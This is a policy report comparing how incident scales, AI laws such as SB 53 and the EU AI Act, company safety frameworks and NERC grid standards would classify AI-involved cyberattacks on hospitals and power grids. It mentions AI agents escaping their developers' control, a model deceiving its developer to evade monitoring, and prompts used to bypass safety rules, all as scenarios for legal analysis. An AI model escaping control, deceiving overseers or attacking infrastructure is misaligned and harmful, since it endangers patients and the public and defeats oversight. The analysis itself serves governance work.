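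The other scale comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent body with links to the insurance industry. It ranks events by total cost and by how many organisations lost at least £1,000, according to IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025). The centre generally rates only events that could cost more than £100 million. A scale based on money suits insurers, but it can easily miss an attack that mainly hurts patients. The Synnovis attack was linked to a patient's death but might not have qualified. Synnovis put its own costs at about £33 million, although the hospitals' losses would have raised the total.

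### One attack, several answers

The table compares the factors used in the main scales and reporting rules. "Potential harm" means that an incident can count before any harm happens.

| Scale or rule | Attacker's intent | Access gained | Service lost | People affected | Potential harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US severity scale | Yes | Yes | Yes | No set number | Yes |
| CIP-008 | Attempts count | Yes | Yes | No | Through failed attempts |
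| DOE-417 | Attempts count | Yes | Yes, in megawatts and time | Yes, in customers | Yes |
| US health breach rule | No | Yes, to records | No | Yes, by records | No |
| CIRCIA proposal | No | Yes, in some cases | Yes | No set number | No |
| CISA's draft form | No | Separate question | Yes, in days | Injuries and deaths | No |
| NIS2 | Asks about malice | If it could cause harm | Yes | No set number | Yes |
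| UK 2018 regulations | No | Not by itself | Yes | Yes | No |

Intent is harder to establish quickly than access or lost service. The published US scale lists possible aims, from nuisance to physical damage, but an intruder looking around a control network may be a spy, a thief or someone preparing to cut the power. Proof of access does little to show whether the intruder could cause an outage. Lost service is the clearest measure and the closest to harm, but it comes too late to serve as a warning.

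Suppose criminals use AI agents to break into a 300-bed hospital in Ohio and disable the staff login system. The hospital diverts ambulances for two days and cancels planned surgery. Investigators later establish that the attackers never reached patient information.

This would rate "high" on CISA's draft form, or "critical" if a patient died because of it. On the national scale it might be a Level 2 or 3, depending on how much neighbouring hospitals could absorb. In the EU, the hospital would have to send a warning within 24 hours. Under the federal breach rule, the hospital would not have to report it, because nobody gained access to the records. If a thief instead stole an unencrypted laptop containing 600 patients' records, the hospital would have to notify the government even if no patient missed an appointment.

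The rules would probably work better if they combined potential harm with evidence of access, such as an intruder holding a working login to the breaker controls. Almost any intrusion into a hospital or utility could have become serious, so if every rule counted potential harm alone, an agency might receive thousands of vague warnings and overlook the few that mattered.

### Nobody has to say whether it was an AI

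None of these scales or reporting rules has a standard category for an attack carried out by an AI system. CIP-008 requires reports to cover how the attacker got in, how far they got and what stopped working. CISA's draft form has fields for the "threat actor's" name and any identifying details, but no question about AI. A hospital could mention AI in the free-text boxes, and CISA's analysts could consider it when they assess the attacker, but neither is required. The EU AI Act requires separate reports of "serious incidents", but mainly from AI companies, and not from a hospital or utility that is only the victim of an attack.

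An unsanctioned AI attack is especially hard to classify on the form, whose incident types include hacking, human or technology errors, and misuse by insiders. An agent that escaped from a company's test and broke into a utility could reasonably count as either of the first two. Organizations reporting under NIS2 must state whether an incident may involve unlawful or malicious acts, which is also hard to judge if nobody intended the attack.

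A severity rating can reasonably leave out whether an AI carried out the attack, since a patient who can't get treatment is harmed just as much either way. But leaving it out of the incident report could slow the response. If responders know that a commercial AI model is running an attack, they can ask its developer to cut off the account and to check whether other copies of the model are attacking other hospitals. The developer's records could also save investigators weeks of work.

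When incident reports don't record AI's role, officials also lose evidence about whether AI makes attacks more dangerous. Suppose agencies receive 1,000 reports in a year, and attackers reach critical systems in 10% of ordinary attacks but 20% of those that AI agents conduct. If agents conducted 100 of the attacks, about 110 would reach critical systems instead of 100, an increase that could easily be chance. If the reports recorded AI's role, officials could compare 20 successes in 100 AI attacks with 90 in 900 ordinary ones, a difference much harder to dismiss.

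NIST has started to ask, in its workshop slides *AI incident response sketching problem space*, whether incidents involving AI differ from other incidents and whether existing guidance is sufficient. It plans to recommend how to respond to AI misuse and malfunctions that threaten national security or public safety.

The form could ask what evidence of AI use there is, such as the developer's logs or stolen instructions left on a server, and whether AI seems to have assisted the attack or conducted it. A yes-or-no question about AI wouldn't be enough, because many victims can't tell whether a person or a model typed the commands. Most would have to answer "unknown", and some would guess. Victims could update their answers later, as they already do with the number of stolen records.

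## Definitions of catastrophe in AI law, company policies and expert surveys

Hospitals and utilities rarely have to report whether an attack involved AI. AI laws and AI companies' safety policies apply only to harm that involves AI, and many of them set numerical thresholds for it. Across laws, policies and expert surveys, the thresholds for serious or catastrophic harm range from one death to 800 million. They differ this much partly because they have different uses. A law may use a threshold to decide when a developer has to file a report, while a survey uses one to define the outcome whose probability experts estimate.

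### The thresholds compared

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, covers "frontier developers", the companies that train the most powerful AI models. It defines a "catastrophic risk" as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. AGORA's public database of AI legislation includes the text as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

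New York's RAISE Act now has the same definition as California's law. The amended text from the New York State Senate uses California's numbers and almost exactly its wording, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also treats the definitions as identical. The original version set the threshold at 100 deaths, and some comparisons of the two laws still give that figure, including Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

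The EU's AI Act sets a much lower threshold because it defines a "serious incident" rather than a catastrophe. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to a person's health, to property or to the environment, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) explains how to apply this definition to high-risk systems, such as AI that helps control an electricity supply. The Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) gave August 2026 as the starting date. The EU has since postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

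Developers of general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT have a separate reporting duty, which a voluntary code of practice explains in detail. Those that sign the code must report a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure within two days and a serious cybersecurity breach within five, according to BCLP's *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*. They must also describe the model's involvement and the root cause, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025). These reports could supply some of the information that hospitals' and utilities' own reports leave out, but only if the developer learns of the attack.

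Companies' thresholds are much higher. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, gave similar figures for harm that a model directly caused and that would not have happened without it. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy several times. Google DeepMind's first Frontier Safety Framework, from 2024, described what a model could do, such as helping an amateur carry out an attack that disrupts critical infrastructure, and gave no figures for deaths or dollars.

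Researchers' thresholds vary even more. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk, counts an outcome as catastrophic if it involves, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. It compares its results with Karger and colleagues' earlier forecasting tournament on threats to humanity, which set the threshold at 800 million deaths, about a tenth of the world's population. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) sorts events in which people lose control of an AI into three degrees and uses about $1.4 billion in damage as the boundary between the lower two.

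| Definition | Deaths or injuries | Money | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: catastrophic risk | More than 50 dead or seriously injured | More than $1 billion in property damage | Foreseeable risk; single incident; certain kinds of conduct by the model |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same | Same | Same |
| EU AI Act: serious incident | One death or one person seriously harmed | Serious property damage, no set amount | Actual harm; irreversible disruption of infrastructure also counts |
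| EU code of practice | Same | Same | Serious cybersecurity breaches also count |
| OpenAI, 2025: severe harm | Thousands dead or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions in economic damage | Future harm that a model could enable |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Thousands dead | Hundreds of billions in damage | Directly caused by a model |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | No number | No number | What a model can do |
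| Saeri and colleagues: catastrophic | More than 1 million dead | More than $100 billion | Within five years; severe political or social harm also counts |
| Stix and colleagues: bounded loss of control | No number | About $1.4 billion or more | People have lost control of an AI |
| Karger and colleagues | 800 million dead | None | Any cause, including AI |

When a definition sets thresholds for both deaths and money, passing either is enough. The ratio between the two varies a lot. SB 53 pairs 50 casualties with $1 billion, or $20 million per casualty, while the survey by Saeri and colleagues pairs a million deaths with $100 billion, or $100,000 per death. US agencies typically value a life at somewhat over $10 million when weighing the costs of safety rules, so SB 53's ratio is fairly ordinary. The survey's money threshold is far easier to reach than its death threshold.

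This can change which events count. GovAI's $100 billion blackout would kill roughly 6,000 to 16,000 people by the earlier extrapolation. That would meet OpenAI's threshold for deaths, but the economic damage would be too small to meet its threshold for damage. Under the survey's definition, the deaths would fall far short of the threshold and the damage would be exactly at it.

### SB 53 clause by clause

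SB 53's definition requires both that the harm be large enough and that the model behave in one of three ways. Some summaries don't make this clear. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, for example, lists the harm and the three kinds of behaviour as if any one of them were enough.

The first part adds deaths and serious injuries together, so 30 deaths and 25 serious injuries would pass the threshold. The law doesn't define "serious injury". Hospital attacks mostly hurt people by delaying their care. If a stroke patient left paralysed by late treatment counts as seriously injured, an attack could pass the threshold with far fewer than 50 deaths.

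The harm must also arise from a single incident, another term the law doesn't define. WannaCry would probably qualify, because one piece of self-spreading software did all the damage. It is less clear whether an AI agent that attacked 80 hospitals one after another over three months would have caused one incident or 80. At the earlier estimate of about 0.7 extra deaths per attacked hospital, the campaign would kill about 56 people, which would pass the law's threshold of 50 only if the attacks counted as one incident.

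The second part, the model's behaviour, excludes a large share of possible attacks on grids and hospitals. The three kinds of conduct are:

- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
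- evading the control of its developer or user.

An AI-assisted attack therefore falls outside the definition however many people die, because people run it. An unsanctioned AI attack clearly falls inside it if the harm is large enough. AI-conducted attacks are harder to classify. Lawyers could argue about whether the people behind the 2025 espionage campaign, who left most of the work to Claude, provided meaningful oversight. They could also argue about whether a model is "evading the control" of its developer when criminals have used prompts to bypass its safety rules.

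This seems like a strange place to draw the line, because the law's own findings name AI-enabled hacking as a possible source of catastrophic risk, and most AI attacks on infrastructure so far have had people behind them. SB 53 regulates developers, and under this definition they have no duty to assess whether their models could help a gang black out a city, even if criminal law already covers the gang. Developers may assess this risk anyway, as OpenAI does under its own framework.

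The law also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model. A model that repeated a factory-set password from an equipment manual would probably not count, even though attackers in Poland relied heavily on such passwords. It is harder to say how the law would treat a model that finds the right page among thousands of manuals, because the information was public but few attackers would have found it.

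Developers have to assess the risks described so far before anything happens. For events that have happened, SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident", and one type requires much less harm than the definition of catastrophic risk does. If a developer loses control of a model and even one person dies or is hurt, the developer has to report it. Harm that results when a catastrophic risk materialises also counts as a critical safety incident. It is unclear whether that harm must itself pass the 50-person threshold, or whether five deaths would be enough if the attack could have killed 60.

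Developers have 15 days to report an incident in California and will have 72 hours in New York. Both states require disclosure within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.

### Does the $1 billion include lost output?

Most of the cost of a blackout is probably lost output rather than destroyed equipment or goods. SB 53 counts only "damage to, or loss of, property". It includes tangible and intangible property, excludes falls in share value, and does not mention lost output or wages.

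The bill's history suggests that lost output doesn't count. A California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft describes a threshold of more than 100 people or $1 billion in "damage to rights in money or property", which would have made it easier to argue that lost income counted. By September 2025, legislators had halved the number of people and dropped the reference to money, according to a later Assembly analysis. *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature*, from the Center for AI Safety's AI Safety Newsletter, also describes the threshold as property damage.

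Two arguments favor a broader reading. The law tells courts to interpret it liberally, and its exclusion of share prices might imply that other financial losses count. The second argument is weak because shares are intangible property, so legislators would have needed to exclude them either way. On balance, a factory's ruined batch or a burnt-out transformer very likely counts, but a lost day's work very likely doesn't. Data that attackers permanently destroy may count as intangible property, which could matter for hospitals.

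If property damage made up a tenth of a blackout's cost, the blackout would have to cost $10 billion in total to pass the $1 billion threshold for property damage. At GovAI's average cost per person-day without power, that is 70 million person-days. If all costs counted toward the threshold, 7 million person-days would be enough.

But a blackout would usually reach the threshold for deaths first. At the earlier estimates of 9 to 22 deaths per million person-days, it would cause 50 deaths after about 2.3 to 5.6 million person-days, before it reached $1 billion even on the broadest reading of "property". The meaning of "property" therefore matters most when an attack kills few people, or when nobody can show how many it killed.

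OpenAI's definition avoids the problem because it refers to economic damage, which would ordinarily include lost output. But its threshold is at least 200 times higher, so the broader wording doesn't make it easier to reach.

### How much of the harm must the AI cause?

SB 53 and the RAISE Act require a model to "materially contribute" to the harm. A model can meet this test even if it was not the only cause and the harm might have happened without it. The earlier RAISE bill was narrower and required the harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum.

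The European Commission's draft guidance instead treats an AI incident as the cause of harm if the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened without it. The cause can be indirect, as when an AI misreads a scan and a doctor then chooses the wrong treatment. The draft limits this to cases where people use the system as intended or misuse it in a way the provider could reasonably foresee.

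The two tests can produce very different results for the same attacks. Suppose a gang uses AI agents to disrupt 100 hospitals and could have disrupted 60 of them without AI. At 0.7 deaths per hospital, about 70 people die. AI accounts for 40 of the attacks and about 28 of the deaths. But at any one hospital, there is only a 40% chance that the attack depended on AI. If officials judged each hospital separately and asked whether the harm would probably have happened without AI, they would attribute none of the 70 deaths to AI.

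If the gang could have carried out only 40 attacks without AI, the chance at each hospital would rise to 60%, and the same test would attribute all 70 deaths to AI. A material contribution test could attribute all 70 to AI in both cases, if the agents did a substantial part of the work.

Material contribution seems the better test for attacks by people, because nobody can rerun an attack without the model to see what would have happened. But the test is vague. Neither state's law defines how much work makes a contribution material, and a model that wrote one routine script would be a borderline case. The New York State Senate's text also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone or something else was responsible. After a hospital attack, the developer could nearly always blame someone else, such as the gang that chose the target or the supplier that left a login unprotected.

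### Other choices that change the verdict

A definition can cover harm that has happened or harm that could happen. SB 53's test for a loss of control, for example, requires death or injury. None is known to have followed the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, so the break-in would not meet that test. It might be reportable under SB 53's heading for models that deceive their developer to get around its monitoring, if there was deception, evidence of a materially higher catastrophic risk, and behaviour outside a test designed to provoke it.

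The clearest public example of an unsanctioned AI attack may therefore not have been a reportable incident. The EU's code seems better suited to such cases because it covers serious cybersecurity breaches. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the code also calls for data on near misses that seem connected to a serious incident.

Definitions also differ in whether they add up separate events. Neprash and colleagues estimate that ransomware attacks on American hospitals caused 69 to 76 deaths over six years. That total passes the threshold of 50 deaths, but probably no single attack in their data did. Experts in the Delphi survey, who revised their answers after seeing each other's reasoning, estimated harm over five years. If the $100 billion is a total for that period, ten separate blackouts costing $10 billion each would reach it. An expert who imagined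 a single event of that size would have been considering a less likely outcome.

The EU's requirement that a disruption be irreversible could exclude some large power cuts and include some brief ones. Under the European Commission's draft, a disruption is irreversible if, for example, it disables a substation that would take years to replace or destroys patient records that nobody can restore. An attack that wrecked one such substation could qualify even if the utility soon supplied its customers by another route, while a cascading failure that left millions without power for a week but damaged no equipment might not.

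The week-long blackout would still be reportable if an AI system caused it and someone died, but the deadline would be ten days instead of two. A hospital's loss of its records would also not count as irreversible if it recovered them after a month. However, the outage could still be reportable if it prolonged even one patient's stay, because longer hospital stays count as serious harm to health. The draft tells companies to send an initial report within two days if they don't yet know whether the damage is permanent, which is sensible because they often won't know.

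These definitions also don't specify whether estimated deaths count. Officials confirmed seven deaths in Spain from the 2025 blackout, but Konstantinoudis and Riou estimated 167. Only the estimate exceeds SB 53's threshold. For Hurricane Maria, the official count of 64 would meet SB 53's threshold but not OpenAI's "thousands", and the later estimate of 2,975 would meet both.

An estimate can be good enough for a legal judgement even if nobody can identify the individual victims. The interval for Spain was 28 to 300, which includes values below 50, but if the errors are roughly normal, there is about a 95% chance that the true figure was above 50. That is well over the usual civil standard of more likely than not. Timing is a bigger problem, because such estimates arrive far too late for a deadline of 72 hours or 15 days.

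### How definitions affect experts' estimates

Saeri and colleagues report that experts gave, on average, a 21% chance (interval 15% to 28%) of catastrophic harm by late 2030 from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks if governments and companies took no further measures against AI risks. With practical and cost-effective measures, the estimate fell to 12%.

The 21% estimate covers a category that also includes biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, so it is not the chance of a catastrophic attack on a power grid. An outcome could also qualify as catastrophic through financial losses or damage to democracy instead of deaths. Saeri and colleagues warn that their figures summarise beliefs, that small changes to the thresholds could shift the results, and that the anchors for different kinds of harm may not be equivalent. On the financial scale, the level below catastrophic ends at $10 billion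 and catastrophic begins at $100 billion, so a $50 billion blackout has no obvious place.

In forecasting tournaments, including the one that used 800 million deaths, estimates for 2030 were between 0.01% and 0.35%. The participants and questions differed, but much of the gap probably comes from the definition. Most attacks that could do $100 billion in damage would kill far fewer than 800 million people, so someone could give a high answer to one question and a very low answer to the other without contradicting themselves.

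In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues rate loss-of-control events by severity, meaning how many people they affect and how badly, and by persistence, meaning how hard the harm is to interrupt. The lowest degree, "deviation", covers events that are fairly easy to contain. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but people can eventually stop it, and "strict" loss of control means human extinction.

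This distinction is useful for a grid attack, which could last an afternoon or a week depending on whether operators can interrupt it. But Stix and colleagues use the same estimate of economic damage for both qualities, so readers can't tell a brief disaster from a lasting one on their chart. They found only 12 scenarios in the literature that were concrete enough to estimate a cost for, two of them about critical infrastructure. The least costly came to $30 billion, more than 20 times the $1.4 billion boundary.

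That boundary may also be too high for power grids. Stix and colleagues based it on the $1 billion threshold that a 2011 US homeland security assessment used for cyberattacks on data, adjusted for inflation. The assessment's threshold for cyberattacks on physical infrastructure was only $100 million. A $500 million blackout caused by an uncontrolled AI would therefore have counted as a national-level event in the assessment but only as a "deviation" in the playbook. If people had told the AI to cause the blackout, the playbook might not cover the attack, because nobody would have lost control of the AI.

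### The case for low thresholds

The best argument for a low threshold is that officials need to learn from small incidents before a large one happens. The European Commission's draft describes reporting as an early warning system for harmful patterns. If authorities heard only about attacks that killed thousands of people, the first report might come too late to be useful. Regulators can also enforce a low threshold, because events that cross it are common enough for them to check whether companies comply.

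The duties are light compared with the harm, so 50 deaths is a reasonable threshold and arguably a high one. Under SB 53, large developers must publish a safety framework, send the state regular summaries of certain risk assessments and report incidents. They don't have to stop releasing a model when its risk passes the threshold. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is at most 0.2% of annual revenue for a company large enough to face it. In New York the maximum will be $3 million for repeat violations.

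One objection to low thresholds is that they produce too many reports. The European Commission agrees, and says that requiring reports only for serious incidents filters out those that need no action. A more serious objection is that developers often can't detect the harm. A hospital may not connect a death with an attack for months, and the developer of a model that anyone can download may never learn who used it. Lowering the threshold doesn't address this problem, and sharing evidence between hospitals, investigators and developers would help more.

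### The case for high thresholds

A high threshold makes more sense for burdensome measures, such as delaying a model or restricting who can use it. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* reports that the framework covers a risk only if it is also plausible, measurable, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Criminals were already attacking hospitals without AI, so a developer that held back every model that might contribute to 50 deaths over several years could release very little.

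Stix and colleagues add that loose definitions could lead to "crying wolf". If people hear that an AI has escaped control every time a program cheats on a test, they may stop taking the idea seriously. GovAI raises the opposite concern about a $100 billion trigger, arguing that other risks would probably justify restrictions first.

The main weakness of a high threshold is that nobody can safely observe a model reaching it. No test measures whether a model could help kill thousands of people through a blackout, so a company has to infer this from smaller tests, and it has commercial reasons to conclude that the danger is still distant. A company can also change its own thresholds, although SB 53 limits this somewhat by requiring large developers to follow their published frameworks and explain any material change within 30 days. OpenAI (2026) published a separate governance framework to show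 how its practices fit the California law and the EU code, but it kept the *Preparedness Framework* as the basis for managing the most serious risks.

High and low thresholds can work together if light duties start at the low one and more demanding measures at the high one. The current rules roughly do this, but they leave a wide gap between the two. If an AI agent caused a blackout that killed about 700 people, as the 2021 Texas storm did, the death toll would be far above SB 53's threshold but below OpenAI's. The law would require a report, but OpenAI's definition of severe harm would not require the company to do more. An intermediate threshold of a few hundred deaths or $10 billion in economic damage, including lost output, would cover such an event. It could trigger outside tests of a model's ability to attack infrastructure, which are more burdensome than a report but much less so than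 withholding the model.

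## How energy regulators assess the risk

Energy regulators decide how well power companies have to protect themselves, while AI laws and AI companies' policies address how developers handle dangerous models. The regulators mostly classify equipment by how much of the grid it could take down. The main North American risk ranking doesn't list attackers who use AI, although much of what regulators recommend would also help against them.

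### Who decides what

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) drafts the mandatory security rules for the high-voltage grid, called the Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards. In the United States, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves them or sends them back. FERC can order NERC to write a standard on a subject, but it doesn't write its own. NERC and six regional bodies audit companies for compliance, and fines can exceed $1 million per violation per day.

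The other bodies have less direct power over security. NERC's information-sharing centre, E-ISAC, passes warnings to utilities and runs exercises. The Energy Department leads the federal government's work with the industry and can issue orders in a grid emergency. CISA gives advice that utilities don't have to follow. State regulators oversee local distribution and most of what customers pay.

In March 2026 FERC approved an updated version of the standard that sorts control systems into tiers. It applies to about 1,673 US organisations, according to PolicyRisk's *Grid Cyber Rules Upgraded* (2026). The table gives the main thresholds in simplified form.

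| Tier | Main examples |
|---|---|
| High | Control centres that oversee whole regions, or that balance at least 3,000 megawatts of generation |
| Medium | A power plant of at least 1,500 megawatts; most control centres that run at least 1,500 megawatts in total; 500-kilovolt substations; systems that can automatically cut off 300 megawatts of demand |
| Low | The rest of the high-voltage system, including most plants above about 75 megawatts |
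| Outside the CIP standards | Most local distribution, smaller wind, solar and battery sites, and rooftop panels |

NERC based the 1,500-megawatt threshold on the reserves that grid operators keep in case they suddenly lose a large plant. A site's tier therefore depends on what would happen if it failed, not on how likely an attack is.

Companies must do much more for systems in the upper tiers. For example, they must require a second login check for remote access to high- and medium-impact systems, but the standards only suggest one for low-impact systems. According to Graham in *GridEx VIII*, companies must test their incident response plans every 15 months for the upper tiers and every 36 months for low-impact sites. FERC has pointed out that most systems are in the low tier.

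### Twenty wind farms below the line

Suppose 20 wind farms in Texas have a capacity of 150 megawatts each. Each is classified as low-impact, but together they could produce 3,000 megawatts, twice the threshold for a single medium-impact plant. The Texas grid prepares for a sudden loss of about 2,750 megawatts, roughly the output of its largest nuclear station. On a very windy day, losing 19 of the farms at once would exceed that. The grid would then automatically cut power to some customers, which might prevent a wider blackout.

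An attacker who had to break into each farm separately would probably fail to disable at least 19 of the 20. Even if each break-in had an independent 90% chance of success, the chance of disabling that many would be only about 39%. On an ordinary day, when the farms might run at 40% of capacity, losing all of them would remove 1,200 megawatts, which the grid's reserves should cover.

The danger is much greater if one login reaches all the farms. If the owner ran them from its own control centre, the centre would count as medium impact because it would control more than 1,500 megawatts. But if the turbine manufacturer also had remote access for maintenance, the manufacturer's systems could fall outside the CIP standards. NERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Roadmap* (2026) reports that perhaps nearly all new generation allows remote access, both within companies and through outside firms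 that NERC doesn't register.

The gap is even larger for smaller sites. Sixty solar farms of 50 megawatts each would also total 3,000 megawatts, but the CIP standards wouldn't apply to any of them. NERC has begun registering many sites of this size, which it calls "Category 2", and plans to study what minimum security they need.

FERC's *Critical Infrastructure Protection Reliability Standard CIP-003-11* (2026) approves stronger rules for low-impact sites to reduce the risk of a coordinated attack on many of them. The approval took effect on 26 May 2026, though CIP standards often give companies two or three years to comply. NERC says the new version still leaves out many basic protections, such as a full inventory of equipment.

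### How NERC ranks the risks

In July 2025, NERC asked the industry to rank 34 security risks. Its *2025 Emerging Security Risks Survey Supplemental Information* illustrates each risk with a hypothetical scenario. In one, a breach at a wind-turbine manufacturer lets an attacker send malicious updates to many turbines. In another, attackers cut off 1,500 megawatts of solar power through a widely used cloud service.

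*CIP Roadmap*, a set of slides by a NERC manager (Buchanan, 2026), reports that NERC received 88 responses. These came from at most about 5% of the US organisations subject to the standards. The slides also report that 43 responses showed fatigue with the number of risks, and that the results were tightly bunched. A difference of a few places in the ranking therefore means little.

NERC then narrowed the list to 22 risks and scored them itself. Likelihood is the average of four scores from one to five: whether similar incidents have happened in roughly the past decade, whether attackers are known to use the methods, how easy the attack is, and how exposed the equipment is. Impact covers how far a disruption could spread, how severe it could be, and whether attackers could coordinate it across many targets. NERC lowers the result where protections exist and then takes the industry's ranking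 into account. The table shows some of the results.

| Risk | Likelihood | Impact | Existing protection | Industry's rank | NERC's final rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supply chain | 4.00 | 4.67 | 2.57 | 1 | 1 |
| Ransomware and other malware | 4.25 | 4.00 | 3.14 | 2 | 5 |
| Weak security at low-impact sites | 3.75 | 3.33 | 2.29 | 12 | 12 |
| Systems that control many small energy sources | 2.75 | 4.00 | 1.71 | 17 | 16 |
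| Outside operators that NERC doesn't register | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.14 | 21 | 17 |
| Attacks on utilities' AI tools | 2.25 | 3.33 | 2.29 | 18 | 21 |

Unregistered operators ranked ninth by NERC's own scores, but fell to 17th after NERC included the industry survey. The drop is worrying because shared remote access is one of the few ways around the coordination problem that GovAI identified. Utilities may know from experience that their suppliers are careful, but they also have an interest in avoiding new rules on the companies they depend on.

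NERC also dropped 12 risks before the detailed scoring, including unusable backups and attacks on black-start plants, which can restart without power from the grid. It says the dropped risks generally had good existing protections, a low estimated likelihood or impact, or a remaining risk that the industry found acceptable. Dropping them makes sense in a ranking of everyday priorities. But unusable backups and black-start attacks could both slow restoration, and the speed of restoration matters more than almost anything else in a catastrophic blackout, so both deserve a closer look.

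NERC's scoring does not identify which events would be catastrophic. It counts only effects on the grid's reliability, leaves out financial losses, and has no scale for deaths. An outage across half the country could get the top score for scope whether it lasted a day or a month.

### What the ranking leaves out about AI

The only AI risk on NERC's list concerns AI that utilities use themselves. In NERC's scenario, attackers tamper with the data behind an automated voltage-control system, which then makes the grid unstable. NERC ranked this risk 21st of 22 and matched it with only one remedy, better incident response plans.

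The low rank seems reasonable for 2025, when few utilities let AI control equipment, but it could change quickly. If NERC raised the risk's likelihood score from 2.25 to 4, the same as for supply-chain attacks, the risk would rise to about tenth in NERC's ranking. A utility that gave an AI agent control of its substations next year would have good reason not to rely on the current ranking.

NERC's list has no entry for attackers who use AI. The Energy Department's 2024 review of AI in energy infrastructure, by contrast, named hostile uses of AI as one of four kinds of risk, along with AI that fails by accident, attacks on AI systems and compromised AI software. One defence of NERC's approach is that AI is a tool for phishing, malware and the other attacks already on the list, so a separate entry would count the same danger twice.

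But the existing entries would then need new scores, and under NERC's method those scores would barely change. Ease of attack is only one of four equally weighted parts of likelihood, so if AI made ransomware attacks a full point easier on the five-point scale, their likelihood score would rise from 4.25 to 4.5, or by about 6%. If AI made every kind of hacking easier, the order of the list would stay much the same even if the total risk had doubled. Utilities can therefore use a ranking to decide where to spend next, but not to judge whether they are spending enough.

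The omission matters less for NERC's recommendations. In January 2026 it proposed requiring a second login check for remote access to low-impact systems and encrypting control signals that travel over phone companies' networks. It also proposed a study of basic measures such as patching and equipment inventories. These measures would help protect systems with weak passwords and exposed devices, whether the attacker was a person or an AI model.

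Progress has been slow. According to Buchanan, by July 2026 the group working on the login requirement had been meeting for about two months, and the encryption study had just started. NERC had also made rules for cloud services a high priority. Morgan Lewis' *Rethinking CIP Compliance for Cloud and Emerging Technologies* (2026) describes a possible "100-series" of more flexible standards for cloud and third-party systems, which might eventually cover some of the AI services that utilities buy.

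### Preparing for an attack that succeeds

Regulators also prepare for attacks without estimating how likely they are. Every two years, E-ISAC runs GridEx, North America's largest grid security exercise. More than 370 organisations took part in GridEx VIII in November 2025, 48% more than in 2023, according to the American Public Power Association (2025).

The organisers tested the response to a coordinated attack by a hostile state. Utility Dive reported that in one scenario, drones targeted a switchyard at a nuclear power station and a transformer station. ThreatBeat's *Energy under threat, NERC says* lists three main recommendations from the report that followed in March 2026, none of which concerns AI. Military bases and utilities should agree on how much power the bases need, grid coordinators and industry leaders should communicate better in a large emergency, and governments should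 clarify what utilities can do about drones.

An exercise that doesn't mention AI can still prepare operators for an AI-conducted attack, because they would have to restore power in the same way. But AI could change the speed and number of attacks. A harder test would have AI agents strike 50 utilities within an hour and return by a different route each time staff locked them out. The next exercise is due in 2027.

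CISA's CI Fortify guidance, published on 5 May 2026, goes further. It tells utilities to assume that in a conflict intruders will already have some access to their control networks, and that phone, internet and suppliers' services may be unavailable. POWER (2026) published an account of it by JP Castellanos of the security company Binary Defense, who describes two aims:

- Isolation: disconnect control systems from business networks and outside companies, and keep supplying the most important customers. Utilities should plan for "safe operations for weeks to months while isolated".
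- Recovery: document systems, keep backups of critical files and practise replacing equipment or running it by hand. Some software needs an outside licensing server before it will restart, so utilities need a plan for that too.

This seems the most useful American approach to a threat that changes quickly. A utility that can run for a month without outside connections is better protected whether the intruder is a state, a gang or an AI agent, and nobody has to predict how skilled the attacker will be. The approach could also shorten outages.

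Isolation would cut off an AI agent that depended on a model in a distant data centre. It wouldn't stop malicious code already in place and set to run at a certain time, or a smaller model running on the utility's own computers. Disconnecting is also hard for a wind farm with no staff on site that depends on its manufacturer's cloud service.

Castellanos sees the guidance as the government formally acknowledging that a state could realistically carry out a destructive attack in the near term. He also thinks AI is helping attackers find exposed equipment and exploit new flaws faster. Both views are plausible, though his company sells security services. CISA's advice remains voluntary. Castellanos suspects that most utilities are less isolated than they assume.

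### The August 2026 order on foreign equipment

On 26 August 2026 President Trump declared a national emergency over foreign equipment in the grid. The official text is the White House's *Declaring a National Emergency to Secure the United States Bulk-Power System* (2026). Several law firms call it Executive Order 14421, but National Law Review's *President Trump Reissues First-Term Executive Order Targeting Foreign-Produced Bulk Power System Equipment* (2026) numbers it 14420.

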